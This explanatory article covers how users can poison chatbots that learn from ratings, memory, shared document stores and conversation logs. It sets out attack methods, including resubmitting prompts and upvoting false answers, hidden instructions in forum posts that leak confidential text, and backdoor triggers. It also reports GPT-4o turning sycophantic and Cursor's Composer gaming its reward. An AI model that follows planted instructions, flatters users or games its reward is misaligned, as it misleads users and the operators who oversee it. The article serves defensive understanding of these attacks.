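# How attackers keep influence over a deployed chatbot by poisoning what it learns from users

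## What does it mean for an attacker to persist in a chatbot?

In security, persistence is an attacker's hold on a system that outlasts the session, account or access that created it. An attacker can gain such a hold on a chatbot without breaking in. Some operators (the organisations that run AI applications and decide what those applications store and learn) keep part of what their users type and click, and later use it as training data, ratings or stored notes. A user poisons the system by deliberately supplying misleading material so that it learns or stores something its operator does not want.

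Suppose an operator retrains a chatbot every few weeks on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. One user wants it to tell people about a made-up animal called a wag. Over a few hundred exchanges, the user steers the chatbot into sometimes saying that wags exist and sometimes denying it, and gives a thumbs up to the replies that say they exist. The operator notices the odd traffic and bans the account, but the ratings have already gone into the next round of training. A month later, another user asks what a wag is, and the chatbot describes the animal. The ban stopped the first user from sending anything more, but it had no effect on this answer.

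The ban and the stranger are invented, but the wag comes from an experiment. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) simulated this attack on two small open language models, using a public dataset of ratings to stand in for honest users. Several hundred hostile interactions were enough to make the false claim appear in answers to questions quite unlike those used in the attack. The experiment did not include a commercial chatbot, so it shows that the attack is possible but not how well it would work against a company's filters.

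### Weights, context and memory

A chatbot consists of a language model and an application around it. The model is a program that takes in a text and computes, piece by piece, what text is likely to come next. The result depends on the model's weights, which are numbers, about seven billion of them in the small models that Hillel and colleagues used. Training sets these weights. A computer runs the model on examples, measures how far the output is from the wanted output, and adjusts the weights slightly to narrow the gap. After release, the weights normally stay the same while people chat, so what one user tells the chatbot doesn't change the weights used to answer the next user.

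A conversation changes the context, the text that the model reads when it produces an answer. The context holds the operator's instructions, the conversation so far and any documents that the application has looked up. If you tell a chatbot your name, it can use the name ten messages later because your message is still in the context. When you open a new conversation, the name is gone. Many applications therefore add a memory, which saves a line such as "the user's name is Ada" and puts it back into the context whenever Ada starts a new chat. This doesn't change the model's weights.

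Hillel and colleagues use the standard notation $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives the answer $y$ to the input $x$. If $x$ stands for the whole context, then an attacker who wants strangers to receive a particular $y$ can try to change either the text that ends up in the strangers' contexts or the weights $\theta$.

Operators change $\theta$ after release through further training. Preference tuning is the kind of training that matters most for the wag. It makes answers that people rated good more likely and answers they rated bad less likely. Model providers collect these ratings from paid annotators and ordinary users, and periodically update their models with them. An update cycle is one round of collecting user data, training on it and releasing the changed model.

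Preference tuning changes numbers the model uses to answer every question, rather than adding a separate rule, so a preference the model picked up on one prompt can surface on another. Operators want this because if users reward clear explanations of tax law, explanations of contract law may get clearer too. The same process carries the wag from the attacker's odd prompts to other users' ordinary questions.

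### How security specialists use the word

The usual definition of persistence comes from ATT&CK, a catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. MITRE defines persistence as the techniques adversaries use to keep access to a system "across restarts, changed credentials, and other interruptions that could cut off their access". For example, an attacker might put a program in the startup folder so that it runs each time somebody logs in, create a second account, or add a key to the list of keys that a server accepts. The attacker may then still have access after the victim discovers that a password was stolen and changes it.

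MITRE also runs ATLAS, a separate catalogue for AI systems. According to Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, it is needed because traditional security models, though still essential, do not fully capture the attack paths that AI introduces. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) lists attack techniques under sixteen tactics, or goals an attacker may have at a given point, including persistence. Its definition of persistence repeats the ATT&CK wording about restarts and changed credentials, and adds that attackers often leave behind altered machine-learning artifacts, such as poisoned training data or manipulated models.

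That wording does not fit the chatbot case exactly. Someone who adds a key to a server keeps access and can come back tomorrow to do something new. The banned user who planted the claim about wags has no access left and cannot revise it. Only the user's influence survives, fixed in the form it had when the training ran. ATLAS still counts this as persistence. The difference hardly matters to people who receive the false answer, but it matters more to an operator estimating the possible damage, because the claim will not change to another subject unless someone poisons the system again.

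The list of persistence techniques in MITRE's ATLAS catalogue has grown as chatbot products have developed. Training Data Poisoning has been listed since 2021. Its current entry covers attackers, including pranksters, who "manipulate feedback and data-collection processes". According to the entry, the resulting behaviour may remain in the trained model after the poisoned data is no longer accessible. In March 2025 MITRE added RAG Poisoning. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the application searches a document store for passages that match the user's question and puts them into the model's context. The attacker plants a document for the search to find.

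In September 2025, MITRE added fourteen entries for agents, which are models that an application allows to act through tools, for example to send email or edit files. It worked on them with Zenity, a company that sells security for agents. One entry, AI Agent Context Poisoning, has two forms. In Memory, the attacker gets a hostile instruction or preference into what the application saves between sessions. In Thread, the instruction stays in one conversation and affects replies until that conversation ends. Another entry covers changes to an agent's configuration files, which affect every agent that shares them. MITRE added entries on poisoned tools in 2026. It also classifies self-replicating prompts as a form of persistence. These make a model copy the prompt into its own output, from which it can reach other models.

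An attacker who can only chat with the bot can't use many of these techniques. Editing configuration files or publishing a malicious tool, for example, requires other kinds of access. An ordinary user can work through ratings, conversation logs, memory, threads and, if the public can contribute to it, the document store.

MITRE grades each technique by maturity as Feasible, Demonstrated or Realized. Training Data Poisoning is graded Realized, while Memory and Thread are graded Demonstrated. The Realized grade applies to the whole technique, including attackers who tamper directly with a training pipeline, so it is not evidence that anybody has planted a false claim in a commercial chatbot through ratings.

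### Persistence as a stage of an attack

Security specialists use kill chains to show how one step of an attack leads to the next, which a catalogue does not do. A kill chain describes an attack as a sequence of stages, and a defender might stop the attack at each one. NVIDIA's *Modeling Attacks on AI-Powered Apps with the AI Kill Chain Framework* describes a five-stage kill chain for AI applications: recon, poison, hijack, persist and impact.

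NVIDIA's worked example is an assistant that answers from a document store, part of which is confidential. In the recon stage, the attacker studies how outside data reaches the model and finds that the store also takes in comments from a public developer forum. In the poison stage, the attacker hides an instruction in a forum post, which the application's own software copies into the store. The hijack happens when a different user asks about the post's topic. The search returns the post, and the model follows the hidden instruction as though it were a legitimate part of the context. Persistence requires no further work from the attacker, because every later question that retrieves the post triggers the instruction again for as long as the post stays in the store. In the impact stage, the user's browser displays the model's answer and, in doing so, sends confidential text to a server that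 the attacker controls.

For applications in general, NVIDIA names four paths to persistence: the history of the live session, memory that carries over between a user's sessions, resources shared by several users, and the plan of an autonomous agent. With agents, the attack chain can also loop, since an attacker may use the first success to poison more data sources or leave an instruction telling the agent to fetch new orders each time it runs. In that last case, the attacker regains something like the access described in the ATT&CK definition.

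The four paths do not include the model's weights. NVIDIA mentions training data poisoning only in passing, as another technique in the poison stage, and the chain fits it less well. In the forum example, the hostile text takes effect first and then persists, whereas a thumbs up has no effect on the attacker's own conversation. The rating is stored in a log until the next update, and the first person to notice any effect may be a stranger weeks later. NVIDIA also remarks that when the attacker is simply a user typing into the chat, the impact typically stays within that user's session. That is true if the application discards its sessions, but if the operator trains on them, the impact can reach other users.

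Another scheme, which Schneier on Security's *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) presented to policymakers and practitioners, has seven steps and treats hostile instructions to language models as a kind of malware. The underlying paper, *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), defines persistence as survival beyond a single inference, or run of the model, and explains that without it an attacker has to insert the hostile text again for every interaction. The paper also distinguishes instructions in outside data, such as emails or calendar invitations, from instructions in the application's own long-term memory. Instructions in an email take effect only if a search retrieves the email, whereas the paper says that memory guarantees reactivation. That seems too strong. It is true if the application loads the whole memory into every context, but NVIDIA recommends recalling memories only when they are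 relevant to the request. In an application built that way, a planted memory also takes effect only when a relevant request retrieves it.

### Where influence can stay

Knowing where the attacker's material is now stored helps an operator decide what to do about a hostile account. The places below come from MITRE's and NVIDIA's descriptions and from the set-up of Hillel and colleagues. The entries about bans follow from who owns the data in each place, and they assume that the operator only closes the account.

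| Place | Whom it reaches | When it takes effect | Survives the end of the session? | Survives a ban? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation thread | Whoever uses that thread, usually one person | At the next reply | Only if someone continues the thread | Not in the attacker's private thread; in a shared thread, yes, while the message remains |
| One user's memory | The owner of that memory | When a later session loads it | Yes | Yes in a victim's account; no in the attacker's own |
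| Store shared by users | Anyone whose question retrieves the entry | After the application has indexed it, at each matching question | Yes | Yes, until someone removes the entry |
| Ratings and logs awaiting training | Nobody yet | At the next update cycle | Yes | Yes, unless the operator also discards the account's records |
| Weights | Every user of the model | From the release of the changed model | Yes | Yes |

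In a private chat, a thread is the least harmful of these. But MITRE points out that an agent in a group channel, such as one on Slack, reads everyone's messages, so one member's message can change how it later treats the others. Threads also last longer than they used to. Models accept longer contexts, so an early instruction stays in the context for more of the conversation, and people return to the same thread over several sessions.

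A user who fills their own account's memory with nonsense mainly harms themselves, and banning the account ends the problem. Poisoned memory is more dangerous when an attacker gets text into the memory of someone else's account, for example through a document or web page that the victim's chatbot reads. The attacker may not have an account to ban, and even if they do, banning it leaves the text in the victim's memory.

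The queue of ratings and logs is the only place in the table where the attack is present but has not yet reached any users. It is easy to overlook, because closing an account and deleting that account's contribution to the next training run are separate jobs, quite possibly for separate teams. After training, the attack moves to the last row of the table, and there is no longer an entry to delete. Its influence is spread across weights that the model needs for everything else, so removing it means retraining the model or going back to an earlier version.

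### Three aims

Attackers want lasting influence for different reasons, and some want to make the system worse in general. MITRE lists this aim separately as Erode AI Model Integrity, under the tactic Impact, and describes an organisation that wastes time and money fixing the system and doing by hand the work it was meant to do. The closest well-known case is Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which users taught to produce abuse in 2016. General damage is easy to notice because users complain and test scores fall. The operator then has strong reason to withdraw the model quickly, so this kind of influence may not last.

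A planted claim is narrower. The attacker wants the model to make one false statement, or show one bad habit on one subject, and otherwise work as before. The wag is a toy version. Hillel and colleagues also planted false financial news and pushed their model towards insecure programming practices, and found that scores on a standard test of general ability hardly changed. An operator who checks a new model only with general tests would therefore miss the claim, because finding it requires questions about its subject.

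A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a particular phrase. Without the trigger, the model answers normally, even on the subject the backdoor targets, so a tester who does not know the phrase is unlikely to discover the backdoor. The drawback for the attacker is that someone must supply the trigger. A banned attacker can do so from a new account, or can choose from the start a phrase that ordinary users will type anyway, though this makes discovery more likely.

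NIST, the American standards institute, makes nearly the same division in the 2023 edition of its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, which lists availability, targeted and backdoor poisoning. The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. For example, if a planted claim appears only in answers about one small company, the company's name is almost a backdoor trigger.

### What an ordinary user controls

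A record in a feedback dataset consists of the prompt $x$, the model's answer $y$ and the rating $f$. An ordinary user chooses the prompt and the rating, but the model generates the answer, and the user cannot edit it before it is logged. The user also has no control over which records the operator keeps, what the filters remove, which training method turns ratings into weight changes, or when the next version is released. Hillel and colleagues note that earlier studies of poisoned preference data typically assumed a more powerful attacker who could write both the prompt and the answer, which is roughly the position of a dishonest contractor or an intruder in the training pipeline.

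Users cannot write the response $y$ themselves, but they can strongly influence it through the prompt. People in the field have regarded user ratings as fairly safe to learn from partly because users can only rate what the model produces, so they cannot type a lie and label it good. But an attacker who finds a prompt that sometimes produces the false statement can resubmit it until the statement appears, then upvote it. If no prompt produces the statement, the attacker has nothing to upvote.

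Users have more control when the operator trains on whole conversations as well as ratings, because their own messages become part of the training material. They also have more control when the application has a memory. Asking it to remember something may be enough to get a sentence stored, although the software still determines whether to save it and when to retrieve it. A user can gain a little more control by opening several accounts or working with other people who have their own, since the operator's ban applies to one account at a time.

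## Which chatbots learn from their users, and what has gone wrong?

Using a chatbot lets an attacker change its weights only if the operator trains on what users type, click or rate. The operators of most large consumer chatbots now do this by default. Some use dialogue-based learning, periodically training a deployed chatbot on its recent conversations with users. Others train on ratings or on whether users accept suggestions. A user's action can take anywhere from two hours to most of a year to affect the model.

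### Tay

Tay is the best-known failure, although nobody outside Microsoft can say how much it learned from users. Microsoft released it on Twitter on 23 March 2016 as a chatbot that imitated a 19-year-old American woman, and anyone on Twitter could talk to it. Some users set out to make it offensive, and within hours it was posting racist and sexist messages. Microsoft took it offline about 16 hours after launch, by which time it had sent more than 96,000 tweets.

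According to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, a Microsoft spokesperson blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills". On 25 March Peter Lee, a corporate vice president of Microsoft Research, apologised in a blog post. Microsoft also said that the attackers had exploited a vulnerability, but it did not publish details of the vulnerability or of how Tay used the messages it received.

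Many of Tay's worst tweets can be explained without learning, because users asked it to repeat slogans and it did. It is unclear, though, whether Microsoft had built in the repeating or Tay had picked it up. Other tweets were not repetitions. When a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay replied that it was made up. Tay may have got this from other users that day, from the text Microsoft used to build it before launch, or from earlier messages in the same exchange.

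Accounts of Tay often leave out the uncertainty about whether it learned from its users. Harvard's *TayTweets with Trolls*, for example, describes Tay as using people's responses to refine its conversational model. Microsoft had encouraged this idea by promising on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. But the same sentence also offered each user a more personalised experience, which Microsoft could have provided by giving Tay a memory of that user, without retraining it. eWeek reported that Tay began by parroting others and later generated offensive messages of its own. That progression would be expected if Tay was learning, but also if users were getting better at provoking it.

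Microsoft's staff may also have written some of the output. Tay had prepared answers for a few sensitive subjects, and later in the day it sent several people almost identical replies condemning Gamergate, an online harassment campaign. Observers suspected from these replies that somebody at Microsoft was editing Tay's output. The tweets are therefore poor evidence of what the underlying system had learned.

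Whether users' influence on Tay persisted depends on the mechanism. That influence may have ended with each reply, stayed in a store of saved phrases, or gone into the weights. Tay came back online by accident on 30 March, which might have helped to settle the question, but it posted about smoking cannabis, then got stuck sending the same sentence several times a second, and Microsoft shut it down again. People usually say that users "taught" Tay, but the public evidence doesn't establish that they did.

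### BlenderBot 3

Meta's BlenderBot 3 is much better documented. It was a research chatbot that could search the internet and keep a long-term memory, and Meta put it on a public website for adults in the United States on 5 August 2022. Users could give each reply a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and after a thumbs down they could choose a reason, such as "off topic" or "rude". Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) explained in *BlenderBot 3* that Meta wanted the public involved because paid workers are expensive and talk about what researchers ask them to, which may not be what ordinary users care about. They also cited Tay as a warning that some users would be hostile.

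Within days, The Independent's *Meta chatbot criticised over antisemitic remarks* (2022) reported screenshots in which the bot said that Jewish people were "overrepresented among America's super rich". Fortune (2022) wrote that the bot seemed unsure whether Joe Biden was president, and that the technology "learns from conversations it has". Readers who remembered Tay could easily conclude that users had corrupted another chatbot.

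BlenderBot 3 could not have learned its antisemitic remarks from users through training, because its weights were fixed during its first weekend online. Shuster and colleagues wrote in a footnote to their paper that training would run in successive large batches and that "the model is not updated online". On 8 August, Joelle Pineau, who ran Meta's fundamental AI research, wrote in a note that Meta AI (2022) added to its launch post that the company had collected 70,000 conversations, which it "will use" to improve the bot. The remarks may have come from the model's original training data, which included Reddit discussions, from its web searches, which could return anything, or from users leading it on within a conversation.

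*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) later presented BlenderBot 3x, a version retrained on the public's conversations and feedback. By then Meta had more than 353,000 conversations from users who had agreed to share them. The researchers used about 227,000 of these, from the first three and a half months, for their experiments. They ran a classifier for unsafe language over the messages and called a conversation adversarial if the classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages. About 30% of participants had adversarial conversations.

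This 30% is made up of people who sent toxic messages or goaded the bot, and some of them presumably had no interest in what it would learn. An attacker who politely gave a thumbs up to a false statement about a company, meanwhile, would count as a standard user. The figure is therefore not an estimate of how many people tried to poison the model.

Hostile users rated messages less often than others, liking about 1.5% of the bot's messages, compared with 2.6% in standard conversations. Paid crowdworkers who judged a sample of the liked messages agreed that they were good 81% of the time in adversarial conversations and 92% of the time in standard ones. Xu and colleagues concluded that much of the feedback from hostile conversations was probably genuine.

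The researchers did not let the public's ratings shape the model unchecked. They trained a separate model to predict whether people would judge a reply good or bad, and used its predictions to label the training data. Its accuracy depended on whose judgements it had learned from:

| Source of the judgements | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Users' ratings | 80.7% |
| Users' ratings, without those of suspect users | 82.0% |
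| Crowdworkers' ratings | 88.8% |
| Crowdworkers' ratings and the filtered users' ratings | 89.2% |

The crowdworkers supplied about 23,000 ratings and the users about 94,000, so each crowdworker rating was far more useful than each user rating. The comparison somewhat favours the crowdworkers' ratings, because the correct answers in the test also came from crowdworkers. Removing suspect users helped only a little here, but *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022) found in a separate test that trolls did much more damage when nobody removed them.

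A small version of the bot got worse when trained on everything users had typed, good and bad together, but improved when it learned from the labelled replies. In the final evaluation, human judges rated 94.4% of BlenderBot 3x's responses as good, compared with 85.3% for the original, and it also gave safer answers in difficult conversations. So a chatbot can improve by learning from the public even when many users are hostile. These results don't show whether anyone slipped a particular false claim past the filters.

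### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, shows how ratings can affect a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Users soon noticed that the model had become sycophantic. It flattered them, confirmed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions.

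OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the preference tuning behind such updates. Reward signals score each answer on criteria such as correctness, safety and whether users like it, and OpenAI chooses how much weight each signal gets. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT.

A made-up example shows why the weighting matters. Suppose that the total reward is

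$$R = (1-w)\,q + w\,u$$

where $q$ is a score for quality, $u$ is a score for how much users like the answer, and $w$ is the weight on users' approval. A blunt, correct answer gets $q = 0.9$ and $u = 0.5$. A flattering, less accurate one gets $q = 0.7$ and $u = 0.95$. With $w = 0.1$ the blunt answer wins by 0.86 to about 0.73. With $w = 0.4$ the flattering answer wins by 0.80 to 0.74, and training will push the model towards flattery. Nobody has rated anything dishonestly in this example, and the only thing that changed is how much the ratings count.

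OpenAI's explanation is similar but less clear-cut. Its early assessment was that several changes, involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, had together weakened the main signal that held sycophancy in check. It thought that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift, since people sometimes favour agreeable answers. It did not publish an experiment that separated the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier and shorter account, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

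OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update based on the test results and user feedback. Using approval both to train a model and to decide whether to release it is a weakness, because a model that has learned to win approval will tend to pass the release check.

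Neither of OpenAI's accounts mentions an attacker. The episode shows that ordinary ratings can help shift a production model in a direction its operator does not want, and that the operator may not notice before release. It doesn't show that a small group could do the same. The preference for agreeable answers was common among ChatGPT's users, whereas an attacker's ratings would have to influence the model despite being mixed with everyone else's. The episode also involved a general change of tone, while Hillel and colleagues planted a false claim about one subject in their much smaller models.

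OpenAI undid the damage quickly. Late on Sunday 27 April, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions in the model's context, and this reduced the problem without any training. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Both steps depended on somebody noticing the problem, and flattery on this scale was easy to notice.

### What providers say about consumer chats

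OpenAI is one of several companies that use their customers' chats. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, read the privacy policies of six American developers and found that all six appear to train on users' chats by default. Some keep the data indefinitely. Kantrowitz (2026), in *Hey, You Should Probably Check Your Chatbot’s Privacy Settings*, listed Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as companies with such defaults.

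Anthropic did not train on consumer chats until 2025, when it changed its terms and asked Claude users to accept or decline. The table is current as of autumn 2026. The entries for ChatGPT come from OpenAI's help pages, and the others come from two press guides to the settings, Engadget's *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* and Business Today's *Can people at OpenAI, Google and Microsoft read your AI chats*.

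| Service | Does the provider train on consumer chats by default? | How can a user keep chats out? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes, on the Free, Plus and Pro plans | A setting, for new conversations only; temporary chats stay out anyway |
| Claude | Yes, on the Free, Pro and Max plans | A setting, for future use only; incognito chats generally stay out anyway |
| Gemini | Yes | By switching off Keep Activity, unless the user submits feedback |
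| Copilot | Yes for conversation activity, no for voice | A setting, for future conversations only |
| Grok | Yes, and on public posts on X | A setting |
| Meta AI | Yes | No opt-out in the United States; an objection form in the UK and EU |

Business customers usually get different terms. OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on* exempts ChatGPT Business, Enterprise and Edu from training, along with the API, which other companies use to build OpenAI's models into their software. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* adds that API customers can choose to share data, for example by giving feedback in the Playground, a page for trying out models. A company that shares nothing may still be using a model that has learned from consumers' chats, including any that an attacker has poisoned, because OpenAI says it trains on chats partly to improve its models' general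 capabilities.

Providers designed these opt-out settings for privacy, and they give little protection against poisoning because an attacker can leave training switched on. Opt-outs by honest users can even help the attacker slightly by raising the poisoning rate, which is the attacker's share of the training data in one update cycle. For $m$ hostile and $h$ honest conversations, the rate is $m/(m+h)$. With 100 hostile conversations and a million honest ones, it is about 0.01%. If half of the honest users opt out, it rises to about 0.02%, which is still tiny. This calculation assumes that the operator trains on everything it is allowed to use, which is unlikely.

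Gemini's exception for feedback matters more for ratings. A user who has switched off training can still contribute by submitting feedback, and so can an OpenAI business customer who opts in through the Playground. An operator counting who can influence its model has to include these people.

An outsider who reads that a provider uses conversations to improve its models doesn't learn which conversations it selects, whether it trains on users' own words or only on the model's replies, or how much weight it gives a thumbs up. King and colleagues found that developers' policies often lack essential information about their practices.

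### From months to hours

These chatbots are updated in batches, so an attacker who gets material into the training data then has to wait weeks or months for the next update. The wait was longest for BlenderBot. Meta began collecting its users' conversations in August 2022 and presented the retrained model in June 2023. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, or one about every ten weeks.

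Cursor makes a code editor with built-in AI. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next change as they type, and pressing the Tab key accepts the suggestion. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) explains that Cursor trains the model on which suggestions people accept and reject. Releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. According to the post, most other providers instead train on fixed datasets or paid labels and release a named model every few months.

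Cursor turns the programmer's choice into a reward. In the simplified version that Jain gives, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

which is positive only when $p$ is above 25%. A model that maximises this reward therefore stays silent when acceptance is less likely than that. The version of Tab that Cursor trained with this method made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

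The speed follows from the mathematics. To improve the average reward $J(\theta)$, Cursor adjusts the weights $\theta$ along the gradient

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, R(s,a)\right]$$

where $s$ is the state of the programmer's code, $a$ is what the model does and $R$ is the reward. In words, each suggestion that earned a positive reward becomes a little more likely in similar code, and each one that earned a negative reward becomes a little less likely. But the formula holds only when the suggestions come from the model with the current weights. After each adjustment the old data is out of date, so Cursor has to put the new model in front of users to get more.

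In March 2026 Cursor extended the approach to Composer, a model that carries out larger programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor can release a new version as often as every five hours. Each cycle uses billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. Before each release Cursor runs automated tests and holds the new version back if they show a significant decline.

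Composer has already learned behaviours that Cursor did not want. Cursor at first discarded training examples in which Composer made an invalid call to a tool, such as one that reads a file. Invalid calls therefore never earned a negative reward, and Composer began to make them on tasks where it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalised for code it had not written. Cursor corrected both problems. Neither involved an attacker, but they show that a flaw in how an operator turns users' behaviour into rewards can change a model within a few cycles.

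Fast update cycles help both attackers and operators. An attacker could see within hours whether an attempt had worked and adjust the next one, whereas with batch updates the wait might be months. The operator has little time for people to examine each version and must rely mostly on automated tests, but it can replace a bad version the same day. The attacker is also competing with a great deal of honest data. Cursor's Tab model handles over 400 million requests a day, which is more than 30 million in a two-hour cycle. Honest data would offer less protection if operators trained separate models for smaller groups. Jackson and colleagues say that Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, and in a company of fifty programmers, one person's behaviour would make up a much larger share of the data.

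### Has anyone confirmed a real case?

None of these episodes is a confirmed poisoning of a current large chatbot through training on its users' input. The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because outsiders would struggle to confirm one. They would have to show that the attacker's records were in the training data, that the model's behaviour changed after the update, and that a model trained without those records behaved differently. Hillel and colleagues could make that comparison because they ran the training themselves. A member of the public who gets a strange answer from ChatGPT or Gemini sees only the answer, which could have come from a poisoned rating, a web page in the original training data, a search result, a promotional message planted in the chatbot's memory of that user, or an ordinary mistake.

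Operators have the records and could investigate, but they would need a reason to look. A false claim about one small company might never give them one, because whoever asked about the company might well believe the answer.

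## How do poisoned conversations change a chatbot at its next update?

The best evidence on poisoned conversations comes from researchers who ran whole update cycles on small chatbots that learn by imitating the people who talk to them. Anyone who talks to such a chatbot, including an attacker, writes part of its next training set.

### From chat log to new weights

The usual method of dialogue-based learning goes back to *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019), which described a "self-feeding" chatbot. The application logs its conversations, and software splits each log into pairs. Each pair contains a context (the last few messages) and a response (the next message). For example, if the chatbot asks whether the user likes the outdoors and the user replies, "I like fishing," that reply is the response and the messages before it are the context. The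 software discards pairs in which the chatbot wrote the response, and a filter may remove others. The operator then fine-tunes the model on the remaining pairs, which means training it further from its existing weights, and releases the updated model.

The operator throws away the chatbot's own lines, even though the goal is to improve them, because a model that trains on its own output tends to reinforce its mistakes. Hancock and colleagues tested this with a small chatbot that had to pick the right reply from 20 candidates. After training on 20,000 examples of people talking to each other, it was right 30.3% of the time. Adding about 33,000 of its own lines lowered its accuracy to 19.3%, and adding only those that seemed to have satisfied the user lowered it to 22.7%. Adding 60,000 lines from users instead raised it to 35.4%.

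For a context $c$ and a response $r$ made up of the tokens $r_1, \dots, r_n$, fine-tuning adjusts the weights $\theta$ to increase

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log M_\theta(r_t \mid c, r_{<t})$$

where $M_\theta(r_t \mid c, r_{<t})$ is the probability that the model gives to the next token of the response, given the context and the part of the response before that token. Suppose the response is "I hate jazz", each word is one token, and the model gives the three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The sum of the logarithms is about −4.6. If training raises the probabilities to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, the sum rises to about −2.6, and the model is now seven times as likely to produce the whole sentence in that context.

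Since $r$ always comes from a user, training makes the chatbot more likely to say what the user said at that point in the conversation. The sum doesn't depend on whether $r$ is true or kind, or on whether a person or a program typed it. An attacker can therefore type the exact answer they want the chatbot to give, which they couldn't do through ratings.

Hancock and colleagues filtered the user messages their chatbot learned from. A classifier estimated from each message how satisfied the user was, and the system kept the message as a training example only if the estimate was above 0.5. Otherwise the chatbot apologised, asked what it should have said, and stored the user's answer for a second training task. Keeping dissatisfied replies out of the data improved accuracy by about one percentage point. The filter was meant to improve quality and would do little to stop a careful attacker. A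 user who seemed satisfied could say something false and still pass it, and nobody checked the answers to the chatbot's question before training on them.

### An attack from one side of the conversation

In *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots*, Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when some hostile users try to make a chatbot toxic, so that it insults, threatens or otherwise harms the people using it. Weeks and colleagues treat Tay as a real case of this attack, but the public evidence doesn't establish that it was one.

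The researchers attacked two chatbots. They built the first, DD-BART, by fine-tuning a language model with 140 million weights on about 13,000 everyday conversations from websites for learners of English. The second was a version of BlenderBot with 400 million weights, an earlier relative of BlenderBot 3. Other chatbots played the honest users, because experiments on people would have been expensive and ethically doubtful. For each victim chatbot, the researchers generated 24,000 conversations of ten messages, which gave 120,000 pairs with a user's message as the response. Each update trained on a random 60,000 of these pairs, and the researchers ran every test five times.

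The attacker could not access the training or write the victim's messages. Automated agents posed as users and put abuse into between 1% and 40% of the conversations. Weeks and colleagues measured the attack by this share of conversations, and the poisoning rates below do the same. The share of abusive messages was sometimes lower, because in one kind of attack the agents kept many of their messages clean.

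After each update, the researchers gave the chatbot 1,000 clean inputs and 1,000 toxic ones, and used a classifier to count the toxic replies. They set the classifier to avoid false alarms. In testing, about 96% of the text it flagged was toxic, but it found only 66% of the toxic text, so the rates in the tables are more likely too low than too high.

### Making the chatbot abusive to everyone

In the indiscriminate attack, the agents tried to make the chatbot toxic whatever a user said to it, so they sent abuse at every opportunity in the conversations they poisoned. The table shows the percentage of inputs that got a toxic reply when the abuse came from a separate chatbot that the researchers had trained on Reddit comments to produce it.

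| Poisoning rate | DD-BART, clean inputs | DD-BART, toxic inputs | BlenderBot, clean inputs | BlenderBot, toxic inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 9.6 | 0.2 | 4.6 |
| 5% | 0.6 | 20.7 | 1.1 | 17.2 |
| 10% | 3.4 | 37.8 | 2.7 | 24.4 |
| 20% | 12.2 | 52.9 | 5.6 | 34.2 |
| 30% | 22.0 | 60.5 | 7.6 | 40.1 |
| 40% | 35.4 | 66.5 | 8.7 | 42.9 |

At a poisoning rate of 1%, DD-BART gave toxic replies to nearly one in ten toxic inputs but only about one in a thousand clean ones, so a polite user would have noticed almost nothing. Weeks and colleagues say it was hard to make the chatbots give toxic replies to clean inputs because their earlier training consisted mostly of non-toxic conversation.

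The training objective suggests another reason. Take all the training examples with one kind of context, and suppose that a share $p$ of them have a toxic response. If the model gives a toxic response with probability $q$ in such contexts, then, ignoring the exact wording, its average score is

$$p \log q + (1-p)\log(1-q)$$

which is highest when $q = p$. A model that fitted the data perfectly would therefore be toxic as often as the examples for that kind of context were. The simulated honest users supplied a great many polite replies to polite messages, which kept $p$ small there. They had little reason to be abusive, so most examples of how to follow an abusive message presumably came from the attacker, even when the attacker had only 1% of the conversations. The gap might be smaller for a real chatbot, because plenty of real users are rude without any plan, as Meta found with BlenderBot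 3.

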